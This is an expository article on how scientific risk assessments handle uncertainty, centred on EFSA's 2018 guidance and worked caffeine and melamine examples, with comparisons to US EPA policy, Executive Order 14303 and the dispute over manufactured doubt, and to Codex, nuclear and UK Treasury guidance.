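# Handling Uncertainty in Scientific Risk Assessments: Methods, Guidance and Their Use for Advanced AI

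## What uncertainty analysis in risk assessment is

Risk assessment is the scientific work of estimating what harm a substance, product or activity could do to people or the environment, and how likely that harm is. Governments rely on it to set limits for pesticides, approve food additives or license reactors, and they usually have to act before the science is complete. Uncertainty analysis is the part of a risk assessment in which scientists identify the limits of their knowledge and work out how much those limits could change the answer. Developers and regulators of advanced AI now also have to judge risks with incomplete science, and they have far less experience to draw on.

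The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on food, has published a detailed procedure for uncertainty analysis that all its assessments must follow. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure, and a longer companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), explains the reasoning behind it. Both define uncertainty as any limit in the available knowledge that affects the range and probability of possible answers, so a gap in knowledge matters only to the extent that filling it could change the answer.

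### The four steps, with caffeine as the example

*The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council, divided risk assessment into four steps that EFSA still uses. Caffeine is a convenient example because nearly everyone consumes it and EFSA assessed it in 2015.

Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause harm. EFSA's *Caffeine* (2015), a factsheet for general readers, lists interrupted sleep, anxiety and changes in behaviour among caffeine's short-term effects. Studies have also linked long-term excessive intake to cardiovascular problems and, in pregnant women, to stunted fetal growth. EFSA had studies of people to draw on, but for most chemicals assessors have animal tests and must judge whether the results apply to humans.

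Hazard characterisation, which American agencies call dose-response assessment, establishes how the harm depends on the dose. EFSA concluded that up to 400 mg of caffeine a day raises no safety concerns for healthy adults, and that up to 200 mg a day raises none for the fetus if the woman is pregnant. This step can hide very large gaps in the evidence. A National Academies committee pointed out in 1983 that agencies worried about cancer risks as small as 1 in 100,000, while the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Assessors had to extend a curve to estimate the risk at lower doses. The committee printed five such curves for a single experiment with benzopyrene in mice. All five could fit the data equally well, but they spread far apart at the low doses that regulators cared about. The committee thought it probably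 impossible in practice to run an experiment large enough to choose among them by fit alone.

Exposure assessment establishes how much of the substance people take in. EFSA combined measurements of caffeine in food and drink with 39 dietary surveys from 22 countries, covering 66,531 people. Average adult intake ranged from 37 to 319 mg a day, depending on the country. The surveys had no data on caffeine supplements.

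Risk characterisation combines the findings on dose and intake. Average intake was below 400 mg in every country, but heavy coffee drinkers can exceed that level. The consultation draft of EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the safety of caffeine* (2015) compared the level with the 95th percentile of intake, the amount that only one adult in twenty exceeds. That percentile was above 400 mg in seven of 13 countries, where between 5.8% and 32.9% of adults exceeded the level. Exceeding a reference level is not the same as being harmed, and EFSA did not estimate how many people caffeine harms. Assessments of chemicals commonly stop at the same point.

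### Uncertainty and variability

Caffeine also illustrates the difference between variability and uncertainty, which are often confused. The half-life of caffeine, the time a body needs to eliminate half of it, averages about four hours in healthy adults but ranges from two to eight. That range is variability, meaning real differences between people. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge on the assessors' part, for instance about exactly where the average lies.

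Suppose half-lives vary among adults with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. If researchers measure nine volunteers, the standard error of their average is 1.5 divided by the square root of nine, or half an hour. If they measure 900, it shrinks to three minutes. They now have very little uncertainty about the average, but the standard deviation among adults is still 1.5 hours.

The two therefore call for different action. Eight hours after taking 200 mg of caffeine, someone with a half-life of two hours has 12.5 mg left, while someone with a half-life of eight hours has 100 mg left. In late pregnancy the half-life lengthens to between 11 and 18 hours, according to *Evaluation of Caffeine Consumption among Pregnant Women from Southern Poland*, which would leave roughly 120 to 150 mg. More research will not remove these differences, but a government can protect the more sensitive people or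 change their intake. EFSA's separate figure for pregnancy, which it drew from cohort studies of birth outcomes, serves that purpose. By contrast, data on how much caffeine pregnant women consume were scarce in 2015, and a survey could fill that gap.

More research usually narrows uncertainty, but it can widen it when a new study finds an effect that nobody had considered. Variability can also become uncertainty, depending on the question. The spread of half-lives among pregnant women is a fact about that population, but for one woman whose half-life nobody has measured, the same spread measures her doctor's uncertainty about her. Some writers call uncertainty that arises from variability "aleatory" and the other kinds "epistemic". Whether assessors need the spread at all also depends on the question. Differences between cups of coffee matter for the effect of one strong dose, but assessors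 generally use the average for the effects of drinking coffee over years, because strong and weak cups even out.

### Whose uncertainty, and at what date

Benford and colleagues treat uncertainty as belonging to the people who make an assessment, at the time they make it, rather than to the substance they assess. The question "how uncertain is the safety of caffeine?" therefore has no one correct answer, because "there is no single 'true' uncertainty". The answer depends on the evidence the assessors could get and the time they had to read it. Information that they could not get or evaluate before the deadline is still missing from their knowledge, even if it exists. Even for measurement error, where statisticians have well-accepted models, the uncertainty depends on someone's choice of model.

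Assessments of caffeine in pregnancy have reached different limits. In 1999 the EU's Scientific Committee on Food found that up to 300 mg a day "appeared to be safe" but left open whether higher intakes were, according to *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 49, Revision 1 (FGE.49Rev1)*. *Dietary Supplements for Weight Management* reports that Health Canada settled on 300 mg in 2003 and that a large systematic review reached the same figure in 2017. Between those dates, EFSA chose 200 mg. More recently, *Common questions and misconceptions about caffeine supplementation* described the 300 mg figure as under re-evaluation because of evidence that smaller doses may raise the risk of pregnancy loss.

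The studies and the people weighing them changed over those years, but human physiology did not. The published figures come without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between 200 and 300 mg comes from different readings of the evidence and how much from different degrees of caution. If each body had stated how likely it thought harm was at 250 mg, readers could at least have seen the disagreement. Benford and colleagues consider such differences legitimate, whether between institutions or between experts in one room, and think decision-makers should know about them.

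### Assessors and decision-makers

Caution comes in because someone has to act on the assessment, usually someone other than the people who carried it out. After several member states raised concerns about caffeine, the European Commission asked EFSA to assess it, but deciding what to do about energy drinks was not EFSA's role. EFSA's experts are called the assessors, and the Commission and the member states are the decision-makers, or risk managers. Assessors characterise the uncertainty, and decision-makers then decide whether and how to allow for it. The Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, has the same rule in its working principles.

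Risk assessment and risk management are separate because they require different expertise. Judging how far a study of rats or of coffee drinkers can be trusted takes scientific training. Deciding what to do about a one-in-fifty chance of harm means weighing it against costs, law and what the public will accept, on which toxicologists have no special authority. The 1983 committee already assigned value judgements about acceptable risk and reasonable cost to management. Assessors and decision-makers still have to agree at the start on what the question means, and it helps if the decision-maker can say in advance how much certainty would be enough.

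Assessors can easily mix value judgements into scientific ones by accident. When EFSA wrote in 2015 that an intake did "not raise safety concerns", it made both a scientific judgement that harm was improbable and a value judgement that it was improbable enough to be acceptable. In 2018, Benford and colleagues advised assessors to avoid undefined words such as "concern" and "negligible" for this reason.

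Decision-makers need assessors to tell them which answers are possible and how likely each one is. Suppose the estimated exposure is 10 units and the estimated safe dose is 20. Based on those figures alone, the exposure is safe. If the exposure could be anywhere from 5 to 15 and the safe dose anywhere from 18 to 25, the ranges show that the exposure is still safe. But if the safe dose could be as low as 12, the ranges overlap, and the decision-maker needs to know whether the chance of an exposure above the safe dose is one in three or one in a thousand. An approximate answer, such as "less than 1%", may be enough to make the decision without a more precise calculation.

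Benford and colleagues argue that decision-makers need an uncertainty analysis as well as a best estimate. People put a question to a scientific body because they are unsure of the answer and their uncertainty matters to what they will do. If it did not matter, they could guess and save the money spent on an assessment.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The most familiar meaning of "how likely" is frequency, as when a fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six. On the frequentist view, probability applies only where variability is the source of the uncertainty. It can describe the share of cups of coffee that contain more than 100 mg of caffeine. It cannot express uncertainty about whether 250 mg of caffeine a day in pregnancy reduces birth weight, because that question has one fixed answer, which the assessors do not know. Much of the uncertainty they face is of this kind,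 including uncertainty about the quality of the data and about extrapolating from animals to people.

EFSA therefore uses subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person or group expects an answer to be true, given their evidence. An assessor who gives an effect on birth weight a probability of about 17% considers it as likely as rolling a six with a fair die. Dice and coins give experts a common scale, so one expert's 17% can be compared with another's.

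One way to test whether a question can be given a subjective probability is to ask whether people could bet on the answer. They can bet on the final score of a football match, because both sides will agree afterwards on who won, but not on whether it will be a "good game". "Is caffeine safe?" is also too vague to bet on until somebody specifies for whom, at what dose and by what measure of harm. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage turned this idea into a formal definition, which implies that subjective probabilities obey the ordinary rules of calculation. Assessors can therefore combine a judgement about hazard with one about exposure by arithmetic.

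Frequencies remain useful, but assessors need to check what they cover before combining them with subjective probabilities. A 95% confidence interval from a study of birth weights describes a frequency. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so an assessor who suspects that the women under-reported their coffee should be less than 95% sure that the true value lies inside it. Experts may give a subjective probability as a range instead of a single figure, with a wide range where the evidence is thin. Some scholars, following the economist Frank Knight, deny that gaps in knowledge can be quantified at all.

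### The order of work

Benford and colleagues divide uncertainty analysis into tasks whose order and depth vary with the assessment. A routine assessment that follows an agreed procedure may need little more than a check for anything unusual, while an urgent one may combine the middle tasks into a single group judgement. A full analysis runs roughly as follows.

1. Define the question, so that a large enough study could in principle settle it. "By how much does 250 mg of caffeine a day throughout pregnancy change average birth weight in the EU?" would pass, even though nobody will run that trial.
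2. List the uncertainties, going through every part of the assessment in turn. For caffeine the list would include the missing data on supplements and the scarce data on intake in pregnancy.
3. Prioritise them. Most will barely move the answer, and the assessors can deal with those together at the end.
4. Quantify the important ones, from data where good data exist and otherwise from the structured judgement of experts.
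5. Combine them, by calculation if possible, since people are poor at combining probabilities in their heads. Suppose the assessors give a 10% probability that average intake in some group exceeds 250 mg a day, and a 20% probability that this much does harm. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of both is 2%. If learning about one would change the other, it could be anything from zero to 10%.
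6. Judge the whole. The assessors adjust the calculated result for everything the calculation left out, including doubts about the calculation itself, and describe in words whatever they could not put a number on.
7. Report the conclusion in the form the decision-maker needs, together with the uncertainties that remain outside the numbers and the assumptions the assessors made about them.

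## The guidance that applies and what it demands

EFSA's procedure binds only EFSA. Assessors at American agencies, nuclear plants and British ministries work under other documents, most of which require much less. The American rules have also been politically disputed since May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to communicate uncertainty and critics replied that the order would help officials discard sound science.

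### EFSA's guidance of 2018

EFSA reached its present rule slowly. In December 2006 its Scientific Committee, which writes methods for all of EFSA's expert panels, adopted an opinion on uncertainty in estimates of dietary exposure. The committee recommended three tiers of analysis: a description of each uncertainty in words, then calculations with fixed values, then probabilities. It also offered the panels a standard table for the descriptions. But it only "strongly encouraged" panels to do any of this, and the opinion covered only exposure, so a panel could still publish a safe dose without explaining how sure it was of the figure.

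In 2012 the committee decided to extend the work to the whole of risk assessment. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* lists a public consultation on a draft in June 2015 and a trial starting in March 2016. Over the course of a year, every panel and unit tried the draft on at least one assessment. Benford and colleagues report that some participants doubted that uncertainty analysis was relevant to their kind of work, and several disliked putting numbers on expert judgement. Others pointed out that urgent requests leave little time, and that in some areas the law requires or risk managers want a plain yes or no.

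The committee made its guidance easier to apply but kept it mandatory. It wrote a 39-page guide, moved the theory into a companion document, and let assessors fit the effort to the time they have. A panel that must answer yes or no may still do so without qualification if there are agreed criteria for how much certainty such an answer needs. The guidance is "unconditional for EFSA", and every assessment must state which sources of uncertainty the assessors identified and their overall effect on the conclusion. The committee's justification is partly legal. The EU regulation that founded EFSA requires transparent risk assessment, which the committee took to include transparency about uncertainty.

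Benford and colleagues use "must" for those duties. The companion document uses "should" when it says that assessors should express in quantitative terms the combined effect of as many of the identified uncertainties as possible. The committee considers a separate number for each uncertainty neither necessary nor possible. A panel might list thirty uncertainties, calculate the effect of three, and then use judgement to account for most of the others when it gives one probability for the conclusion. It must describe in words any uncertainties it could not include, because the probability then depends on assumptions about them.

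The committee preferred numbers partly because readers interpret phrases such as "low uncertainty" differently. Such phrases can also hide value judgements, as "concern" did in the caffeine opinion, and they are little help to anyone comparing an exposure with a safe dose.

The guidance applies to EFSA's panels and staff, and EFSA also intends it for organisations that do scientific work on its behalf. It does not bind the European Commission. The requirement to use it was unconditional but did not take effect everywhere at once. EFSA began using the guidance in general scientific areas in autumn 2018 and planned to phase it in over the following years for regulated products, which need authorisation before they can be sold. Most assessments of these products follow a standard procedure, so assessors need to look only for non-standard uncertainties, those the procedure does not already allow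 for.

### American guidance before 2025

American guidance developed piecemeal, and very little of it requires anyone to quantify uncertainty. The National Research Council's 1983 committee, which set out the four steps of risk assessment, was concerned mainly with consistency. It wanted agencies to write down in advance which assumption their staff would use wherever the science left a choice, such as which curve to draw below the tested doses. EPA published its first such guidelines in 1986. Fixed assumptions make assessments comparable, but they can hide uncertainty, because assessors all make the same choice and don't have to show what a different one would have given.

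The Council returned to the subject in 2009 with *Science and Decisions*, which defined uncertainty as "lack or incompleteness of information". It advised EPA to characterise uncertainty and variability in all the key steps of a calculation, in as much detail as the decision needed. The Council's reports are advisory, though they are very influential in Washington.

In 1997, EPA set out its position on probabilistic methods in a policy statement and a set of guiding principles for Monte Carlo analysis. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input, such as body weight and daily water intake, calculates the exposure, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of exposures. EPA agreed to accept such analyses if analysts documented their input distributions, separated variability from uncertainty as far as they could, and, where possible, also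 reported an ordinary single-value estimate.

EPA's 1997 policy did not require assessors to run simulations. It also excluded human dose-response until EPA had studied the matter further, although that is often where the uncertainty is greatest, as the five curves for benzopyrene showed. An assessor could therefore follow the policy fully and still compare a calculated 95th percentile of exposure with a safe dose that had no stated uncertainty. The World Health Organization later published a probabilistic method for dose-response.

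EPA's later documents extended the advice without making it compulsory. Under its 2001 guidance for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land, assessors start with a single-number estimate and move to a probabilistic analysis only if the decision warrants it. A 2014 white paper collected methods and case studies from across the agency.

### Executive Order 14303

The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* is an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, that Trump signed on 23 May 2025. Its stated purpose is to restore public trust in science, which it claims has fallen because of irreproducible research and the government's misleading use of science. Two of its examples concern worst-case assumptions. The National Marine Fisheries Service had based an opinion on a projection for the North Atlantic right whale that the agency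 believed was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned the opinion. Agencies had also relied on RCP 8.5, a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal by the end of the century than the estimated recoverable reserves.

A decision-maker who receives a worst case without a probability cannot tell whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million. EFSA's committee accepts cautious assumptions but wants assessors to quantify how much of the uncertainty those assumptions cover. The order goes further and discourages the assumptions themselves.

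The order defines gold standard science by nine tenets, one of which is that it should be "communicative of error and uncertainty". Federal employees must document uncertainties, including how these propagate through any models. They must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or they are otherwise relevant. When they communicate a finding, they should also say how uncertain it is.

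These rules apply to every employee who produces or uses scientific information, which makes them formally stronger than anything EPA had written for itself. Each agency head designates a senior appointee to enforce them. Outsiders cannot sue under the order, and any statute that requires something different overrides it. The order also directs agencies to allow for dissenting views when they update their integrity policies.

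The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) followed with instructions on 23 June. It asked for quantitative measures of uncertainty "such as confidence intervals, error margins, or sensitivity analyses", together with an explanation of the study's limits. This is less than EFSA wants. A confidence interval covers only sampling error. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer changes if an assumption changes, but not how likely the assumption is to be wrong. An agency could supply both without stating how sure it was of its conclusion.

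OSTP also wants agencies to discourage extrapolations "well beyond the data's scope", especially in regulation. Taken literally, this would disqualify most assessments of cancer risk, because animal studies are too small to measure the low risks that regulators worry about.

### What EPA has done under the order

OSTP asked agencies to submit and post their plans by 22 August 2025. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* came out on 29 January 2026 and covers the period to July 2025. Its discussion of uncertainty mainly describes practices EPA already followed, such as putting error bars on graphs, running sensitivity analyses, comparing scenarios and noting possible sampling bias. EPA promised to look for gaps in its existing documents and to develop measures of progress.

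A follow-up, EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), lists 11 activities from August 2025 to January 2026 and the tenets each one serves. EPA says only two of them serve the uncertainty tenet. One is an update of competency policies for laboratories and other organisations that produce environmental measurements. The other is a preliminary plan and literature survey for a new fluoride toxicity assessment, which EPA says serves all nine tenets although the assessment has barely begun.

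The list also includes a proposed rule on how EPA evaluates chemicals already in commerce. EPA does not list the tenet on stating uncertainty for this rule, although such a duty would probably matter more there than anywhere else. The general training course and the measures of progress were still in preparation. EPA does not report in either document how many of its assessments state their uncertainty in numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the order has changed how often they do so.

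### The dispute and the history of manufactured doubt

The critics mostly object to who applies the tenets rather than to the tenets themselves. Michaels and Wagner (2025), in *Fool's gold*, argue that the order lets political appointees override the conclusions of government scientists. David Michaels ran the federal workplace safety agency from 2009 to 2017, and Wendy Wagner is a law professor. In an article for *The Atlantic*, which Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted, they explain how they expect this to work. Every study has limitations, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can tell staff to list every caveat, relevant or not, and then declare the evidence too uncertain to act on, without having to disprove the finding.

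Tobacco companies used this method for decades. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies only needed to keep open the question of whether smoking was safe, and one way to do that was to pay for research that raised further questions.

Michaels and Wagner contrast this with the American ban of 1978 on chlorofluorocarbons as propellants in spray cans. Industry groups argued that the evidence was too uncertain because it came from models predicting damage to the ozone layer. Later work confirmed the models, and the scientists behind them won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Waiting for certainty in that case would have allowed more damage to the ozone layer, though one success picked with hindsight does not prove that regulators should always act on early models. Michaels and Wagner now worry about PFAS, a family of more than 12,000 long-lasting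 industrial chemicals. Manufacturers have tested only a fraction of them, so a company can create the gap in knowledge that later counts as a reason not to regulate.

The administration rejects these criticisms. Taylor (2025), in *Ruse or Reform?*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, accused critics of caring more about policy outcomes than about scientific rigour. Kratsios did not directly answer the complaint about enforcement, but he argued that people appointed to represent the public should help direct research that the public pays for.

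Seven scientists, including the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, tried to make the order workable in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). They advised agencies to apply the tenets mainly to findings on which many studies converge, and less to single studies. For example, each study linking smoking to lung cancer might fail some of the tenets, but the studies together meet them. They also advised agencies to hold criticisms of a finding to the same standard as the finding. If agencies followed this advice, it would be much harder to discard a body of evidence one study at a time.

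A year later Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, collected cases for the blog of an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists. The case that best fits the charge is a page on autism and vaccines by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Since November 2025 the CDC has stated there that "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that vaccines contribute to autism. Studies of this kind can never rule out a possibility completely. The CDC's statement would be true whether the chance were one in three or one in a billion, and the passages that Gehrke and Pacenza quote don't indicate which is meant. The statement therefore fits poorly with the order's own rule on communicating the degree of uncertainty.

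Some of Gehrke and Pacenza's other cases are disputes over which studies to rely on. In March 2026, EPA proposed weaker rules for ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, citing gold standard science and newer research. Gehrke and Pacenza trace the studies that found lower toxicity to chemical industry consultants and funders. Those ties are a good reason to check the studies closely, but they don't show that the studies are wrong.

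Formaldehyde is harder to judge. *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026) reports that EPA cited the order in December 2025 when it revised an evaluation the previous administration had finished that January. EPA proposed to drop the cancer and long-term toxicity values from its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) and to base the acute value on irritation instead. It attributed concerns about the IRIS values to two federal advisory committees, and it still found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. But Gehrke and Pacenza report that EPA considers peer review unnecessary for the new calculation, after using peer reviewers' comments against the old one. This looks like the double standard that Lupia and colleagues warned about.

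In May 2026 EPA ended the IRIS programme. According to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), an internal memo told EPA offices to review their past use of IRIS assessments, of which there are more than 500. The memo echoed industry complaints that IRIS scientists were too cautious. EPA replied that any change to a permit or standard must still go through a public process. EPA had deliberately kept IRIS apart from the offices that write regulations, to protect its science from industry influence, and those offices will now assess toxicity themselves. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to distinguish assessment from management but advised against splitting the two between separate organisations, so the move does not in itself go against the committee's advice, although it does remove that protection.

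The courts offer only partial protection. Foley Hoag's *EPA Still Has Authority To Regulate In The Face Of Uncertainty* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld EPA's listing of two PFAS as hazardous substances. The judges held that requiring absolute scientific certainty would have paralysed the Superfund law. The ruling helps an agency that wants to act on uncertain evidence, but it does little to address Michaels and Wagner's fear of an agency that does not.

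### Codex, nuclear reactors and British ministries

Under the Codex working principles, food assessors should explicitly consider uncertainties at each step, document them, and quantify them as far as is scientifically achievable. The principles are voluntary, but Codex texts serve as a benchmark in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1855 (revised in 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessments of reactors. A plant operator that wants to change its licence may calculate how much the change would raise the yearly frequency of core damage. NUREG-1855 explains how to treat three kinds of uncertainty in that figure. Analysts express uncertainty about inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump, as probability distributions. They test uncertainty about the model by rerunning it with other plausible assumptions. If the model leaves something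 out, such as earthquakes, they can extend the model, show that the omission could not matter much, or restrict the proposed change. NUREG-1855 is guidance, so operators may use other methods.

The UK Treasury published the Aqua Book in 2015, after errors in a government model had forced ministers to cancel a competition to run the West Coast railway. The book covers all government analysis. Analysts must explain the uncertainty in their results to the commissioner, the person who asked for the work, and the commissioner must make sure this explanation reaches whoever makes the decision.

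None of these documents deals specifically with AI developers, for whom the EU has a separate code.

| Body | Document | Legal force | What assessors must quantify | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA | Guidance of 2018 (Benford and colleagues) | Unconditional for EFSA's panels and staff | The combined effect of as many identified uncertainties as possible | The Commission, member states and the public |
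| National Research Council | Reports of 1983 and 2009 | Advice | Uncertainty and variability in key steps, to the depth the decision needs (2009) | Agency decision-makers |
| EPA | Monte Carlo policy and principles of 1997, with later guidance | Agency policy; simulation is optional | Mainly exposure, if the assessor chooses a probabilistic analysis | EPA's risk managers and reviewers |
| US President | Executive Order 14303 of 2025 (White House) | Binds federal employees, subject to statute; outsiders cannot enforce it | No set measure; employees document how uncertainty propagates through models | Agency decision-makers and the public |
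| White House science office | Instructions of June 2025 (OSTP) | Directs agencies under the order | Confidence intervals, error margins or sensitivity analyses | Other scientists and the public, with a yearly progress report to OSTP |
| Codex Alimentarius | Working principles for risk analysis | Voluntary, with some weight in trade disputes | Uncertainty in the risk estimate, as far as is scientifically achievable | Risk managers |
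| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | NUREG-1855, revision of 2017 | Guidance | Input uncertainty as distributions; the effect of other model assumptions | The Commission's staff |
| UK Treasury | Aqua Book of 2015 | Government guidance without statutory force | Uncertainty in the result, in proportion to the decision | The commissioner of the analysis |

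## Defining the question and listing the uncertainties

In 2008, milk products containing high levels of melamine, an industrial chemical, made children in China severely ill. The EU prohibited imports of Chinese milk, but biscuits and chocolate made with Chinese milk powder could still have reached European shops. The European Commission asked EFSA for urgent advice on the "possible (worst-case) exposure of the European consumer", and EFSA answered five days later. Benford and colleagues later used EFSA's statement as a test case for the methods in their companion document. Their figures are only illustrative, and EFSA has since replaced the assessment. The case is still useful here because it is short enough to follow from the first step.

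### Turning a request into a question

"Worst case" can mean several things. In 2008, EFSA imagined a child weighing 20 kg who ate 42 grams of chocolate a day, its estimate of the 95th percentile. It assumed that a quarter of the chocolate was milk powder containing 2,563 mg of melamine per kg, the highest level reported in Chinese infant formula. The child would consume 2,563 × 0.25 × 0.042 ÷ 20, or about 1.35 mg of melamine per kg of body weight a day. That is 269% of the tolerable daily intake (TDI) of 0.5 mg per kg, an amount that people can consume every day of their lives without appreciable risk.

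Benford and colleagues took the Commission's words more literally, to mean the most exposed child in Europe. That would be a one-year-old weighing about 6 kg who ate 50 to 100 grams of the most contaminated chocolate in a single day. This child's intake would be 11 to 66 times the TDI. They also asked a milder question, whether the 95th percentile of intake among children who eat contaminated chocolate exceeds the TDI. For one-year-olds, they calculated a 95% probability that between 0.4% and 5.5% would exceed the TDI. The 95th percentile is above the TDI only if more than 5% of the children exceed it, so for this age group it probably isn't.

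The same request can therefore produce the answers "nearly three times the TDI", "at least 11 times" and "probably below it". Some of the spread comes from different assumptions about the inputs, but most comes from different readings of two words. Assessors who leave the question vague may argue about the evidence when they are answering different questions.

A vague version of the question would be:

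*Is chocolate made with Chinese milk powder safe for children?*

A repaired version would be:

*Among one-year-olds in the EU who ate chocolate made with contaminated Chinese milk powder in autumn 2008, did the 95th percentile of melamine intake in a day exceed 0.5 mg per kg of body weight?*

The revised question replaces "safe" with a threshold and specifies the children by age, place and date. Because intake differs from child to child, it also specifies a percentile, which gives a single number. In principle, a study could answer this question by weighing every such child and measuring the melamine in everything they ate.

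Benford and colleagues advise assessors to check a draft question word by word and replace any words that are ambiguous, such as "high", or that contain a hidden value judgement. Some properties, such as whether a chemical is genotoxic (able to damage DNA), cannot be measured directly. For these, assessors can use the definition in law or official guidance, which specifies the data they need and the criteria for interpreting them. Decision-makers have to agree to the main question, but assessors can define its parts themselves.

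A conclusion expressed in words needs the same treatment. "Melamine can damage human kidneys" contains no number, but it is either true or false, so assessors can give a probability that it is true. For this reason, Benford and colleagues reject the idea that a qualitative assessment can have only a qualitative uncertainty analysis.

### How the type of assessment sets the effort

EFSA distinguishes four types of assessment, mainly by how much of the uncertainty an agreed procedure already covers. In a standardised assessment, which is usual for products that need authorisation, the procedure covers every step. For example, a default factor of 100 usually allows for differences in sensitivity between animals and people and among people. Assessors treat such standard uncertainties as covered and look for non-standard ones, such as a study that departed from the test guideline, a poorly reported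 result or a default value that may not suit the product. If they find none, they record that they looked, and the uncertainty analysis is finished. If they find a few, they can judge how much the result would change if better information resolved all of them.

Where no procedure exists, or the non-standard uncertainties are too large for it, the assessment becomes case-specific. The assessors then have to plan the work themselves and look for uncertainties in every part of it, though they can still use default values for some parts.

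Urgent assessments, such as the one on melamine, leave time only for a quick search and one collective judgement of everything the assessors found. Benford and colleagues do not accept urgency as a reason to skip the uncertainty analysis, because working quickly makes the answer more uncertain. They suggest setting aside time to brainstorm about each main part of the assessment in turn.

The last type is writing or revising guidance, in which assessors examine a standard procedure itself. Decision-makers specify what the procedure should achieve and how reliably, and assessors estimate the probability that it will do so. This can justify more rigorous work than assessing a single product would, because other assessors will apply the procedure many times. If the assessors writing the guidance set a safety factor exactly large enough, any extra uncertainty about a particular product will leave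 people with less protection than intended. Rounding the factor up allows for some of that uncertainty.

Many existing procedures became standard by convention, without a check of this kind. EFSA's panels may keep using them until the guidance is due for revision. This is practical, but it means that when an assessor reports "no non-standard uncertainties", the assurance may depend on a procedure that has never been tested for how cautious it is.

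### Searching for uncertainties

Benford and colleagues recommend a systematic search so that assessors are less likely to overlook something important. It has four steps.

1. List the main parts of the assessment, such as hazard and exposure.
2. List every input to each part, including data, estimates, default values and expert judgements.
3. Check each input against a list of common types of uncertainty. For published studies, use an established appraisal checklist if one suits the study design.
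4. Check the methods too, both within each part and in the way the parts fit together.

EFSA's list for inputs has eight named types of uncertainty and a ninth for anything else. The table shows the eight named types, a shortened form of the question assessors should ask about each, and what the search found for melamine.

| Type of uncertainty in the inputs | Question to ask | Melamine example |
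|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Could the data or the scenario mean more than one thing? | No details of the toxicity study behind the TDI |
| Accuracy and precision | How good were the measuring methods? | Unknown accuracy of the melamine measurements |
| Sampling | How large was the sample, and how did researchers choose it? | 491 batches of formula from 109 companies |
| Missing data within studies | Could the reason for the gaps bias the result? | None listed |
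| Missing studies | Is all the necessary evidence available? | None listed |
| Assumptions | What evidence supports the default values? | Body weight of 20 kg; chocolate with 25% milk powder |
| Statistical estimates | What does the confidence interval leave out? | None listed |
| Extrapolation | Do the data concern the right product, people, place and time? | Infant formula used in place of milk powder, and European chocolate in place of Chinese |

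The absent toxicity study could go under either "missing studies" or "ambiguity". It does not matter which one assessors choose, because the list is meant to help them find uncertainties rather than classify them.

Most scientists are less familiar with the list for methods, because the usual checklists cover the quality of studies rather than the reasoning that connects them. Assessors ask whether the calculation leaves out a relevant factor, such as another source of exposure, and whether its fixed values are suitable. They ask how well the structure of the model or argument represents the real process, and what evidence supports that structure. They also review how they searched and filtered the literature, where they relied on expert judgement, and whether anyone has compared the results with independent data. They then check whether any uncertainties depend on one another.

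In the melamine case, this part of the search showed that EFSA had compared a few days or weeks of eating chocolate with a limit meant for a lifetime, and that nobody knew how long kidney damage took to develop. Better measurements of milk powder would not have solved this problem. The calculation also assumed that a 20 kg child would eat the 42 grams, an amount derived from average consumption across the whole EU population.

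Assessors should list every uncertainty that might matter, including those they doubt will. EFSA's assessors must then judge how much the listed uncertainties could change the answer, which goes beyond the listing of caveats that Michaels and Wagner feared. Assessors can list forty uncertainties and still be nearly certain of the answer if the combined effect is small. To decide which uncertainties deserve separate study, they consider how large each one is and how strongly it affects the result. They can do this by judgement or, if they have a calculation, by sensitivity analysis.

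### How far to refine the analysis

In 1996, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, described six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The melamine case can illustrate all of them.

- **Level 0** identifies the hazard without estimating its size. Melamine can damage the kidneys.
- **Level 1** is the worst case, with every input at its extreme. The most exposed child takes in 66 times the TDI.
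- **Level 2** is a plausible upper bound, which uses high but more credible values for at least some inputs. EFSA's figure of 269% is roughly of this kind.
- **Level 3** is a best estimate from central values. The companies with contaminated formula had a median highest reading of 29 mg per kg, and putting that in place of 2,563 would by itself reduce EFSA's figure from 269% to about 3%.
- **Level 4** is a single probability curve, which gives the chance of exceeding each level of intake but mixes variability with uncertainty.
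- **Level 5** is a family of curves that keeps the two apart. The statement that between 0.4% and 5.5% of one-year-olds would exceed the TDI, with 95% probability, comes from an analysis at this level.

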